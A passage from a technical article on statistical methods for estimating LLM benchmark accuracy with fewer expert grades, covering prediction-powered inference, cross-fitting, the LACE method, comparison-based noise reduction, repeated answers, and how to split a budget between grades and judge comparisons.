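Reusing the grades adds variance because β now has its own sampling error, but the increase is only about 1% in the example. With fewer grades or a weaker signal, the added variance can outweigh the reduction from the adjustment. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and a very large pool, the adjustment helps only if the correlation between the signal and the true label exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of grades. In terms of R², the threshold is 1% with 100 grades, 2% with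 50 and almost 6% with 20. The pilot table's 23% is well above all of these, but R² may be too low with a judge that does poorly on the subject.

The common version of the method calculates β by dividing the covariance in the graded subset by the variance in the pool. Mani and colleagues also found that this makes the estimate slightly biased, and that the usual formula tends to understate the standard error. The formula treats β as known, although the evaluator fitted it to those same grades. Sood gives a similar warning about using a small labelled sample to convert a judge's scores into win probabilities.

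One solution is *cross-fitting*. The evaluator splits the graded questions into two random halves, estimates β on each half and applies it to the other, then averages the two results. The estimate is again provably unbiased, because no grade helps choose the coefficient applied to it. But each β now comes from half as many grades, so the signal must predict the grades better for the adjustment to help. With 100 grades, the R² threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

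### Prediction-powered inference and related methods

Survey researchers in the 1970s used a version of this adjustment called the generalised regression estimator, which used facts known about everyone to improve estimates from the few people they interviewed. In machine learning, the adjustment is better known as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a term that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

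The original form of PPI fixes β at 1. This works well when the proxy predicts the grade itself well, as a reliable model grader's verdict of right or wrong does. A win over an anchor answer predicts the grade much less accurately. In the example, setting β to 1 gives an estimate of 68% with a standard error of 4.8 points, which is slightly larger than the standard error without the comparisons.

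*PPI++* (2023) adds "power tuning", which estimates the best coefficient from the data. A coefficient of 0 gives the grades-only estimate, and 1 gives plain PPI. In simulations with 10,000 unlabelled examples, the tuned estimate behaved like plain PPI when the predictions were accurate and like the grades-only estimate when the predictions were very noisy. In between, it did better than both.

Software for PPI may report a different coefficient from the one derived here, because it usually compares the graded questions with the ungraded ones rather than with the whole pool. The target model won 64.3% of the 900 ungraded comparisons, so the difference is 6.7 points instead of 6. This changes the best coefficient from 0.46 to 0.42, but the estimate is still 71.2%.

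Chen and colleagues identify the estimator with the lowest possible variance in large samples. It estimates how likely an answer is to be correct given each value of the signal, averages those probabilities over the pool, and adjusts for any remaining error in the graded subset. For a yes/no signal, this is the weighted calculation with 87.3% and 41.4%. They prove that it has the same large-sample variance as PPI with the best coefficient and as a maximum likelihood fit of the judge's error rates. The variances match because a straight line can always pass through both averages when x has only two possible values.

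With three or more values, a straight line may not fit. For example, if the judge can declare ties and the questions are so hard that both models usually fail, most ties are between two wrong answers, so a tie is closer to a loss than to half a win. The developer can instead estimate accuracy separately for wins, ties and losses, as long as each group contains enough grades. In a simulation with a three-valued signal and a curved relationship, Chen and colleagues found that estimating each value separately gave narrower intervals than using a single coefficient.

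There is also an older correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which uses the comparisons very differently. It starts from the equation w = ac + (1 − a)e, where c and e are the shares of correct and wrong answers that win, and solves for accuracy:

a = (w − e) / (c − e).

With the true values from the pilot table, this estimator gives exactly 70%. With values estimated from the 100 graded answers (c = 62/74 and e = 9/26), it gives 61.8%. Dividing by c − e, which is about 0.5, doubles the errors in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this estimator has a larger variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect.

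| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate read as accuracy | 65.0% | 1.5 points, plus bias |
| Grades only | 74.0% | 4.6 points |
| Plain PPI (β = 1) | 68.0% | 4.8 points |
| Best coefficient (β = 0.46) | 71.2% | 4.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 61.8% | 8.1 points |

The standard errors assume that the true rates are those in the pilot table.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, where the target was people's preferences instead of correctness. They took three pairs of models with 414–494 votes each, treated a random 10% of the votes as known, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to predict the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and calculated 90% intervals for each.

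The intervals based on the judge's picks alone sometimes missed the true win rate in every split. Tuned PPI and the efficient estimator gave intervals 27–30 points wide that contained it close to 90% of the time. Plain PPI's intervals were 35–44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76–96. But the usual formula gives an interval only about 24–26 points wide from the 41–49 known votes alone, so the adjustment corrected the judges' bias without reducing the number of human votes needed. Based on the published error rates, the judges' picks explained only about 2–22% of the variation in the votes, so they could do little to narrow the intervals.

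### The gap between two models

The same method can estimate how much more accurate one model is than another. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas but do not test them on real data. For each graded question, y becomes model A's grade minus model B's, which is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The signal can be a direct comparison of the two answers.

In the earlier example, A is right 70% of the time, B is right 60%, and the judge picks the correct answer in 85% of discriminative pairs, so R² is about 20%. If specialists grade both models' answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, adding the judge's comparisons on all 1,000 lowers the standard error of the accuracy gap from 6.4 points to 5.8.

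The gain is small, but a preference for B's style, which could reverse the earlier ranking, adds no bias here.

### Accuracy by difficulty

An overall accuracy of 71% can hide large differences, for example between common drug pairs and rare ones. Estimating accuracy for each kind of question is harder because each kind has only a share of the grades. Zhang and colleagues designed LACE (Local Augmented Control-Variate Evaluation) for this problem.

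LACE applies the adjustment separately at each point along a scale such as difficulty. It estimates accuracy at each point using weighted averages that give the most weight to questions close to that point. It also fits separate coefficients at each point, one for each cheap signal, with a penalty that pulls them towards zero when there is little data. The method can also handle unordered categories such as subject, but this has been tested only in simulations.

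Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks: MATH-500, ScienceQA, MMLU, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and ARC. The target models were Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B. Three of the benchmarks had a scale related to difficulty, such as school grade or number of solution steps. For the other five, the scale was the length of the text.

Claude Opus 4.6, the judge, rated each answer's chance of being correct using three differently worded prompts. The average rating and how much the ratings varied were two signals. The judge also compared the answer with each of the three anchor models' answers, in both orders and with ties allowed, which gave three more signals. The sixth signal was the target model's stated confidence.

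The researchers already had grades for every answer. They drew 50, 100 or 200 graded questions at random, estimated the accuracy curve from those, and measured its error against the curve from all 500 grades. They repeated this 100 times for each benchmark and model. The relative efficiencies, averaged over benchmarks and models, were:

| Method | 50 grades | 100 grades | 200 grades | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
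| Judge's rating only, local coefficient | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Six signals, one set of coefficients for the whole benchmark | 1.44 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| Six signals, predicted correctness in place of grades | 3.21 | 2.88 | 2.01 | 2.65 |
| LACE: six signals, local coefficients | 5.40 | 5.76 | 5.43 | 5.53 |

LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of grades. The method in the third row trains a model on the grades to predict whether each answer is correct, then averages the predictions. It does well with 50 grades because the predictions are less noisy than the grades. Its advantage shrinks with more grades, because they reduce the noise in the other methods but don't remove all of the third method's bias.

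### Why LACE's gain is so large

At a relative efficiency of 5.5, 100 grades would give the same precision as 550. The figure is this high partly because the target was the curve for the 500 questions in the pool. With 200 of the 500 questions graded, the gain for the wider population can't exceed 2.5, whatever signals are used. Converting the published figures with the formulas above gives population gains of roughly 3.8 with 50 grades, 3.0 with 100 and 2.0 with 200. The conversion is approximate because the pool formula is exact only for separate groups.

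LACE and the version with one set of coefficients share the same target and six signals, so the choice of target doesn't explain the gap between them. By the pool formula, a gain of 1.57 corresponds to an R² of 36% and a gain of 5.5 to 82%. Letting the coefficients vary along the scale would therefore have to more than double the share of variation that the signals explain.

That could happen if a signal's relationship to correctness differed between questions. For example, if high confidence went with correct answers on easy questions and wrong answers on hard ones, the two effects would nearly cancel in a single coefficient. Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which the useful signals reverse in this way. LACE achieved a gain of 2.1 for the population, while a single set of coefficients did slightly worse than grades alone. This shows that LACE works when relationships reverse, but not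 that such reversals occur in real benchmarks.

The results on real benchmarks are hard to explain this way. For Qwen3 32B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, one set of coefficients gave gains of only 1.03–1.07, while letting the coefficients vary with passage length gave gains of 3.0–3.5. Both results could hold only if the relationship between the signals and correctness changed drastically as passages got longer, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The local averages were broad, with a bandwidth of almost half a standard deviation of the scale, so the coefficients couldn't change abruptly. Zhang and colleagues do not report R² for the real benchmarks, although it would have helped settle the question.

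On the three benchmarks that group questions by level, school grade or number of steps, the gain was also much smaller when they estimated accuracy separately for each group, with no smoothing between neighbours. Averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and model, the relative efficiency was about 0.9 with 50 graded answers, 1.3 with 100 and 2.2 with 200, compared with 5.6, 5.8 and 5.0 with smoothing. In the worst case, Qwen3 32B on ScienceQA with 50 graded answers, the adjustment nearly tripled the error. ScienceQA spans 11 school grades, so each had only four or five graded answers on average, too few to fit six coefficients.

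The 1.57 is a better guide than the 5.5 for a developer who wants a single overall accuracy, because the overall estimate also uses one set of coefficients. For accuracy by subject or difficulty level, the results for exact groups are the closest match.

### What the comparisons added

The comparisons were the most useful of the six signals. Without them, LACE kept only 42% of its efficiency with 50 grades, 47% with 100 and 52% with 200, so its relative efficiency fell to between 2.3 and 2.8. Removing the average rating, the variation between ratings or the stated confidence left 74–89% of the efficiency. But the comparisons also took six of the nine judge calls for each answer, and the paper does not test whether six more ratings would have done as well.

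The comparisons with the strongest anchor probably helped most. That anchor was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as the judge, and the prompt asked which solution was more likely to have the correct final answer. Opus 4.6 is nearly always right on school mathematics and science, so its answers in effect served as an answer key. A tie with its answer usually means the target model is right too, and a loss means it is wrong.

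This kind of answer key is available only when the judge or anchor is much better at the questions than the target model, as Opus 4.6 was for the three small or older models in this test. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 as both judge and strong anchor, the overall gain fell from 5.5 to 3.8 with Llama-3.1-8B and to 4.5 with GPT-OSS-20B. Replacing only the judge cut the cost of the calls from $0.041 to $0.001 per answer with either model.

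These results suggest that a cheap judge can be good enough, but they add to the doubts about the size of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B is much smaller than Qwen3 32B, one of the models it judged. The limit from *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* corresponds to a relative efficiency of 2 for a judge no more accurate than the target model. That limit applies to estimates of overall accuracy that use only the judge's own verdicts. LACE uses extra signals and estimates a different quantity, which could explain some of the efficiency above 2. It would still be surprising for an 8-billion-parameter model to come so close to Opus 4.6.

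All eight benchmarks are public and have definite answers, and the judges may have seen many of the questions in training. The drug-interaction questions are a harder test. If the strongest available model often gets them wrong, a tie with its answer is weak evidence of correctness, and the developer should predict the gain from the R² in a pilot on those questions.

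## Reducing noise when every answer is graded but the benchmark is small

Suppose the developer has an exam of 30 drug-interaction questions with an official answer key. Grading costs almost nothing, but with so few questions, the standard error of the target model's score is 9 percentage points if its true accuracy is 60%. The adjusted estimate for partly graded pools doesn't help here because it requires a larger pool of ungraded questions.

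Dong and colleagues designed their method for small mathematics benchmarks, where scores are noisy. Other models write two solutions to each question, the target model judges which is better, and the method uses these choices to reduce the noise in the target model's score. The estimator is unbiased, and the reported results are good. But the paper's theory predicts no gain if the target model answers questions and compares solutions in separate calls.

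### Two sources of noise

A score on a small benchmark is noisy for two reasons. The exam might have contained easier or harder questions, and the model might have answered the same questions differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. The two variances add up:

variance of a grade = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose the target model has a 90% chance of answering each easy exam question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one, and half of the questions are easy. Its average accuracy is 60%, so the variance of a grade is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.09 comes from differences in difficulty between questions and 0.15 from chance variation in the model's answers to the same question.

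In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise on many benchmarks. A simple model of how difficulty varies fitted the data well and implies that half of the variance is within questions.

Dong and colleagues want to reduce within-question noise, but some of their motivating examples involve noise from the choice of questions. In their conference slides, they point to a benchmark with regularly updated questions, on which one Qwen model scored 23.1% in December and 47.8% in January. Some of that difference probably comes from the change of questions, and comparisons on a fixed set of questions can't remove that part.

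### The efficient influence function

Let y be the grade (1 or 0), x the question, and z the comparison, meaning the two solutions and the target model's choice between them. Let τ(x, z) be the probability that the target model's answer is correct, given the question and the comparison. Let m(x) be the probability given the question alone, which is the average of τ(x, z) over all the comparisons that could have come up for that question. If a is the accuracy, then

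y − a = [m(x) − a] + [τ(x, z) − m(x)] + [y − τ(x, z)].

The first bracket measures how easy the question is, the second measures how favourable this comparison happened to be, and the third is what the first two leave unexplained. The brackets are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of y.

An *influence function* describes how far each observation pulls an estimate from the true value. For an ordinary score it is y − a. The *efficient influence function* is the one with the smallest variance possible, given what the evaluator already knows. Here the evaluator can generate as many comparisons as they like for any question, so they can work out how comparisons vary and subtract the middle bracket. This leaves

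[m(x) − a] + [y − τ(x, z)],

and the corresponding estimate of accuracy is

mean of [y − τ(x, z) + m(x)].

The evaluator takes the grade, subtracts the correctness predicted from the question and the comparison, and adds the average of that prediction over new comparisons on the same question.

Comparisons remove the variance of the middle bracket, which is the variance of τ(x, z) within a question, averaged over questions. They therefore reduce noise only if the predicted correctness varies between comparisons on the same question.

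### The algorithm

1. For each question, generate 11 pairs of solutions and have the target model judge each pair.
2. Split the questions into random groups. For each group, train a model on the other groups' grades to predict whether the target model's answer is correct. This is the cross-fitting described earlier.
3. For each question, calculate the prediction for the first comparison and the average prediction for the other ten.
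4. Take the grade, subtract the first prediction and add the average. The mean over all questions is the estimate.

Suppose the target model answers a question correctly, the first prediction is 0.7, and the other ten average 0.6. The question contributes 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9. The first comparison was more favourable than usual, so the method treats part of the success as luck.

All 11 comparisons come from the same procedure, so the correction averages zero however bad the predictions are. Bad predictions therefore increase the estimate's variance without biasing it.

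With 15 or 50 questions there is too little data to train a predictor. Dong and colleagues first tried converting the text to numerical vectors and training a small neural network on them, but the vectors had far too many dimensions for so few questions. They instead gave Gemini 3 Flash the question, the two solutions and the target model's choice, and had it estimate the probability that the target model answered correctly. Its estimates were more reliable without worked examples in the prompt. Because Gemini doesn't learn from the benchmark's grades, the evaluator can skip the splitting step.

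Dong and colleagues say the estimator guarantees lower variance, but their proof requires the predictions to converge on the true τ(x, z) as data accumulates. A fixed language model's predictions need not converge on it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested. One remedy would be to multiply the correction by a coefficient estimated from the data, as in the adjusted estimate.

### Why separate calls should give no gain

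The target model sees only the question when it answers, and sees the question and two solutions when it compares them. If these are separate calls, the random choices in one don't affect the other, so for a fixed question, whether the answer is correct is independent of the comparison. Then τ(x, z) equals m(x) for every comparison, and using the comparisons removes no variance.

The comparisons can look informative even when they can't reduce the noise. In the exam example, suppose the target model picks the better solution 95% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Over the whole exam, its own answer is right 67% of the time when it picks well and 37% when it picks badly. But whether it picks well or badly, its answer is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 30% on a hard one. A good choice is evidence that the question is easy for the model, but it doesn't help us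 tell whether the model was lucky with its answer, which is the only kind of noise the method can remove.

When the calls are independent, the correction only adds noise. If the predictions for a question have a standard deviation of 20 points across comparisons, the correction raises the standard error on a 30-question exam from 8.9 points to 9.7.

Dong and colleagues address this condition in a remark, arguing that the independence is "naturally violated" because the target model also helps to produce the comparison. But using the same model twice doesn't create the dependence they need. Two tosses of a bent coin are independent once we know how bent it is, and separate answers from a model are independent once we fix the model and the question. Wang's formulas also treat separate answers to the same question as independent.

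Their simulation avoids the problem by making the solutions depend on the target model's error. The correct answer is a random number x, and the target model's answer is x + ε, where ε is its error on that attempt. Each of the two solutions is x + ρε plus its own noise, with ρ = 0.8 for one and 0.6 for the other. By the paper's formula, a single solution with ρ = 0.8 removes 41% of the variance when ε has a variance of 1, and a solution with ρ = 0 removes none. In the real experiments, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions, and neither has access to the random choices in a call to another model.

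An evaluator can deliberately make answers dependent by generating them with the same random seed. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this with different models answering the same prompt, which cut the number of samples needed to compare the models by up to 75%. A shared seed would probably help much less when one model answers two different prompts, because its word choices would soon stop matching. Dong and colleagues don't mention sharing seeds.

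Dependence would also arise if the target model compared the solutions in the same conversation in which it had answered the question. The comparison prompt in Appendix C of the paper contains the question, the two solutions and the judging criteria, but not the target model's own answer. The paper also lists answering and comparing as separate steps. The calls were probably independent, although the prompts alone aren't proof.

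### Comparing the target model's own answer

The objection doesn't apply if one of the two solutions is the graded answer, because the comparison then gives information about that answer as well as the question. Suppose correct answers beat an anchor answer 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, on both easy and hard questions. On a hard question, a win raises the probability that the answer is correct from 30% to 53%, and a loss lowers it to 11%.

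The new comparisons then require new answers from the target model, though nobody has to grade them. With ten new answers per question, the standard error in the exam example falls from 8.9 points to 8.5. Grading a second answer to each question would lower it to 7.4, and grading all 11 would lower it to 5.9. A developer with an answer key would do better to grade the extra answers, so the comparisons make sense only when each grade is expensive.

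### What Dong and colleagues found

They tested ten target models on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. In the first setup, GPT-5 mini wrote both solutions. In the second, GPT-5 mini wrote one and DeepSeek-V3.2 the other. They treated each model's score on the full benchmark as the truth, and measured how close they could get to it using only some of the questions. These are the average gaps, recalculated from the published estimates:

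| Benchmark | Questions used | Ordinary score | First setup | Second setup | Estimates closer than ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 points | 2.3 | 2.2 | 20 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 points | 2.7 | 1.7 | 16 of 20 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 points | 0.7 | 1.2 | 17 of 20 |

For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 47% on all of GPQA Diamond but only 32% on the 50 questions, and the method raised the estimate to 37.6% in the first setup. The four AIME estimates that got worse were for two models whose ordinary score already matched the full score, so any correction would have made the estimate less accurate.

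The paper defines improvement as the reduction in the gap to the full score. The published improvements for GPQA Diamond and AIME match this definition apart from rounding, but three of those for GSM8K don't:

| Model | Setup | Published improvement | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | First | +3.40 | +1.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | Second | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Second | +0.24 | −0.30 |

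The paper repeats the same three estimates in a later table, where the arithmetic is consistent, so the mistakes are probably in the improvement column. With the corrected figures, the method improved 17 of the 20 GSM8K estimates instead of 19, which hardly changes the overall result.

### Why the results are hard to explain

The ordinary score differed from the full score in 56 of the 60 cases, and the method moved the estimate in the right direction in 53 of those. If the calls were independent, it should have done so only about half the time. The models answered the same questions and the two setups used the same grades, so the 56 cases aren't separate tests, but the pattern is still striking.

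It is also better than the method should manage even if the answers and comparisons were dependent. Let n be the number of questions in the subset, π their share of the benchmark, V the variance of a grade and U the part of V that lies within questions. The gap between the subset score and the full score is 1 − π times the difference between the model's accuracy inside and outside the subset. Its variance is (1 − π)V/n. Comparisons on the subset can reveal only luck in the subset's answers, which contributes (1 − π)²U/n to that variance. On average, the method can therefore remove at most

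(1 − π) × U/V

of the mean squared gap. The table compares this limit with the reported reductions.

| Benchmark | Limit if all variance is within questions | Limit if half is | Reduction, first setup | Reduction, second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 75% | 37% | 71% | 67% |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 25% | 58% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 46% | 86% | 67% |

All six reductions exceed the limit implied by Wang's model of difficulty, and both AIME reductions exceed the limit that holds for any benchmark. The limits apply to the average over many subsets, so a single subset could exceed them by chance.

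A test against repeated answers raises the same doubt. For five models on GPQA Diamond, Dong and colleagues compared their method, which used one answer and 11 comparisons per question, with the average score of 12 answers. In each of two setups, their method was closer to the full score for four of the five models. Its average gap was 2.0 points in the first setup and 1.8 in the second, compared with 2.9 for the repeated answers.

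But averaging 12 answers already removes about 92% of the within-question variance. Removing more of that noise can't help much, so the method's advantage must come from chance or from information about other questions. The budgets were also equal only in calls to the target model. The comparisons required an additional 22 solutions and 11 predictions per question, though the solutions can be reused for other target models, and a comparison may take less compute than a full answer.

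If the 12 repeated answers cover the same 50 questions, a correction for luck should move each model's estimate towards its average score over those answers. The method did this for four models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 78% with single answers and averaged 76.8% over 12. The method raised its estimate to 80.6% in the first setup and 81.4% in the second, which was closer to its full score of 82.8% but further from its average on those questions.

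The correction moved the full AIME scores by about three points on average, which does not fit the possible explanation that the researchers averaged the predictions over the whole benchmark instead of over fresh comparisons on the same question. Averaging over the whole benchmark would turn the method into the adjusted estimate from the previous section. That estimate can correct for an unusually easy or hard subset, but it makes no correction when the subset is the whole benchmark.

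The first comparison may also have differed systematically from the other ten. On the full GPQA Diamond benchmark, the method lowered 19 of the 20 scores, while a correction that averages zero should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. This could still be chance if all the target models judged the same solutions. A systematic difference wouldn't explain why the method raised some models' scores on the subsets and lowered others, nearly always in the right direction.

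Chance is hard to rule out because there were so few subsets. Dong and colleagues drew one from GPQA Diamond, two from GSM8K, and three from AIME, including one with 25 of the 30 questions. They also changed the judging instructions on one of the AIME subsets, but this tests the effect of the prompt, not of which questions were drawn. They ran the method on all of GPQA Diamond and AIME, so they already have the predictions needed to redraw thousands of subsets without running it again.

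A more direct test would be to generate and grade new answers in separate calls, then combine the new grades with the old comparisons. If the method still worked as well, the comparisons could not be detecting luck in particular answers.

Until someone runs these tests, the corrected scores are a poor basis for ranking models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each got 29 of the 30 AIME problems right. In the first setup, the method estimated their accuracy at 96.9% and 92.7%, and Dong and colleagues suggest that this reveals a difference not visible in the ordinary scores. If the calls were independent, the four-point gap is noise that the method added.

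### Repeating the answers instead

When grading is cheap, it is simpler to have the target model answer each question several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a benchmark where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should average the grades for each question first and calculate the standard error from those averages, because treating every answer as a separate question would make the score look too precise.

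For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes the within-question noise entirely.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, is a poor substitute. It can change the model's accuracy and can turn noise within questions into noise between them. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions.

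Repeated answers are especially useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because the questions' difficulty largely cancels out. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, they must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. If the evaluator compares the models question by question and averages over many answers, a difference of 2–4 points is typically enough.

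For the developer's 30-question exam, 12 answers per question would lower the standard error from 8.9 points to 5.8. More answers per question could not lower it below 5.5, so the developer would need more questions to go lower.

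## Dividing a budget between grading and comparing

Suppose the developer has $2,000 for a new round of evaluation. A specialist charges $20 to grade an answer, and a comparison costs 20 cents, including the anchor answer and the judge's reading of the pair in both orders. The developer could buy 100 grades and no comparisons, 50 grades and 5,000 comparisons, or anything in between.

Survey statisticians call this problem *double sampling*. In 1938, Jerzy Neyman considered surveys that collect cheap information about many people and expensive information about a few of them. William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* later presented the version that applies to the adjusted estimate used here.

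### The best mix

Let N be the number of questions with comparisons and n the number of those that also get grades. If the accuracy is a, the variance of the adjusted estimate is

a(1 − a) × [(1 − R²)/n + R²/N].

This is the earlier efficiency formula, except that the developer now chooses how many questions to compare. More grades reduce the noise in the part of correctness that the comparisons don't explain, and more comparisons reduce the noise in the part they do explain.

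Let a grade cost 1 and a comparison cost k, so that a budget worth B grades must cover n + kN. An extra unit of money spent on grades lowers the bracket by (1 − R²)/n², and the same money spent on comparisons lowers it by R²/(kN²). At the best mix these are equal, which gives

n/N = √(k(1 − R²)/R²).

Putting this back into the variance gives

[a(1 − a)/B] × [√(1 − R²) + √(kR²)]².

Spending everything on grades gives a variance of a(1 − a)/B, so comparisons pay only if the sum of the two square roots is below 1. For k below 1, that is the same as

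R² > 4k/(1 + k)².

If a comparison costs as much as a grade or more, it never pays.

With the pilot table's R² of 23%, comparisons are worth buying only if each costs less than about one fifteenth as much as a grade. If each costs one hundredth as much, the developer should grade about 18% of the compared answers, which cuts the variance by about 14%. A $2,000 budget then buys roughly 95 grades and 500 comparisons instead of 100 grades alone. This lowers the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.2 if the target model is right 70% of the time.

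The best share of answers to grade is (1 − k)/2 at the break-even price and smaller at lower prices. So if comparisons are worth buying, the developer should compare more than twice as many answers as the specialists grade. Comparisons on the graded questions don't help until there are enough comparisons on ungraded questions.

The table gives the best share of compared answers to grade, followed by the reduction in variance relative to spending everything on grades.

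| R² | Break-even cost of a comparison | Comparison costs 1/10 of a grade | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/78 of a grade | Don't compare | 44%, 0.6% | 14%, 4% |
| 23% | 1/15 | Don't compare | 18%, 14% | 6%, 20% |
| 47% | 1/6 | 34%, 11% | 11%, 37% | 3%, 44% |
| 80% | 1/2.6 | 16%, 47% | 5%, 71% | 2%, 77% |

The reduction in variance can't exceed R², even if comparisons are free. Once a comparison costs a hundredth as much as a grade, making comparisons more informative helps more than making them ten times cheaper. In the pilot example, letting an ideal judge declare ties raises R² from 23% to 47% and the saving at the same price from 14% to 37%.

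The break-even rule also implies that specialists should rarely make the comparisons. If comparing takes a specialist half as long as grading, R² would have to exceed 89% for the comparisons to be worthwhile. Even an ideal judge that could declare ties reached only 47% and 60% in the earlier examples. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators took longer to compare work than to decide whether a client would accept it, so no value of R² would have justified the comparisons.

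The developer doesn't need a precise value of R² to choose a mix when comparisons are this cheap. A pilot of 50 grades could easily put R² anywhere from 5% to 54%. Buying 95 grades and 500 comparisons instead of 100 grades raises the variance by 1% if the true R² is 5%, and lowers it by 41% if the true R² is 54%. Even if the comparisons turn out to be useless, the variance rises by only 5%.

The same mix is best if the developer only wants the accuracy on a fixed pool of questions, because fixing the pool reduces the variance of every mix by the same amount. If the pool has fewer questions than the formula recommends comparing, the developer should compare them all and spend the rest of the budget on grades.

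### The factor-of-two limit

When comparisons are cheap, the saving depends mainly on R², which may be low if the target model is better than the judge. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the target model can save at most half the grades.

The theorem applies to a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. The judge's *agreement* is how often its verdict matches the grade. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the target model's accuracy, a, then R² is at most 50%, so the relative efficiency is at most 2.

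The proof starts from the four ways to guess an answer's grade from the judge's verdict: following it, reversing it, always guessing "right", and always guessing "wrong". Under the theorem's assumption, none has a lower error rate than always guessing "right", which is wrong 1 − a of the time. If p is the chance that an answer is correct given its verdict, the variance that remains in its grade is p(1 − p), which is at least half the error rate of the best guess for that verdict. Averaged over all answers, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − a)/2. The grades' total variance is a(1 − a), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2a), and the relative efficiency is at most 2a.

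This limit is slightly tighter than the published limit of 2. If the target model is right 70% of the time, 100 grades can be worth at most 140 grades.

A better statistical method can't avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator using the same grades and verdicts has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best coefficient. But they assume that the evaluator picks which answers to grade with equal probability and uses no information about individual questions. They also treat judging an answer as about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the target model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

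High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving. Suppose the target model is right 90% of the time and the judge approves 90% of answers at random. The judge's verdicts are then correct for 82% of answers, but R² is zero. The saving is also small on yes/no questions if the target model correctly answers every question the judge does, and some others. Whenever the target model is wrong, the judge has the same wrong answer and approves the mistake, so the relative efficiency can't exceed 1.125.

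The experiments produced smaller savings than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading another's. The best possible relative efficiency stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

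Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts consistently helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the relative efficiency was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The relative efficiency stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for slightly weaker models such as GPT-4.

Dorner and colleagues also checked whether a judge that is weaker overall might be much stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, Claude and Llama, the relative efficiency was below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects. It exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4 and in one when Llama did.

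Their only test with comparisons used MT-Bench, where experts chose between responses from six models, and GPT-4 predicted the experts' choices. The relative efficiency came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. These results are for predicting experts' preferences, which may be harder or easier than predicting correctness.

The mathematics carries over to wins and losses because it applies to any yes/no signal. But agreement between wins and correctness is a poor measure of the judge's ability, since it also depends on the anchor. In the pilot table, the target model's answer was correct and won, or was wrong and lost, on 77% of questions. That is above the target model's accuracy of 70%, so the limit doesn't apply, even if the judge couldn't have answered the questions itself. The limit can also apply to a judge that never makes a mistake. Suppose the target and anchor models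 are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. An ideal judge that has to pick a winner then agrees with the grades only 59% of the time.

The developer can check this in a pilot. If wins match correctness less often than the target model is right, R² is below 50%. In that case, if a comparison costs more than about a sixth as much as a grade, buying comparisons can't give a better estimate than spending the whole budget on grading.

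### Choosing which answers to grade

So far, every compared answer has had the same chance of being graded. The developer could instead send specialists more of the answers whose correctness is hardest to predict. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer selects answers at random with known probabilities and weights the grades accordingly.

Each compared answer contributes its predicted chance of being correct. If a specialist grades it, the developer adds the grade minus the prediction, divided by the probability that the answer was selected for grading. Suppose a losing answer is correct but has a predicted chance of 40% and a one-in-eight chance of selection. It contributes 0.4 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2 if selected and 0.4 otherwise. Over repeated draws, its contribution averages to 1, the grade for a correct answer, and this average would be the same for any prediction.

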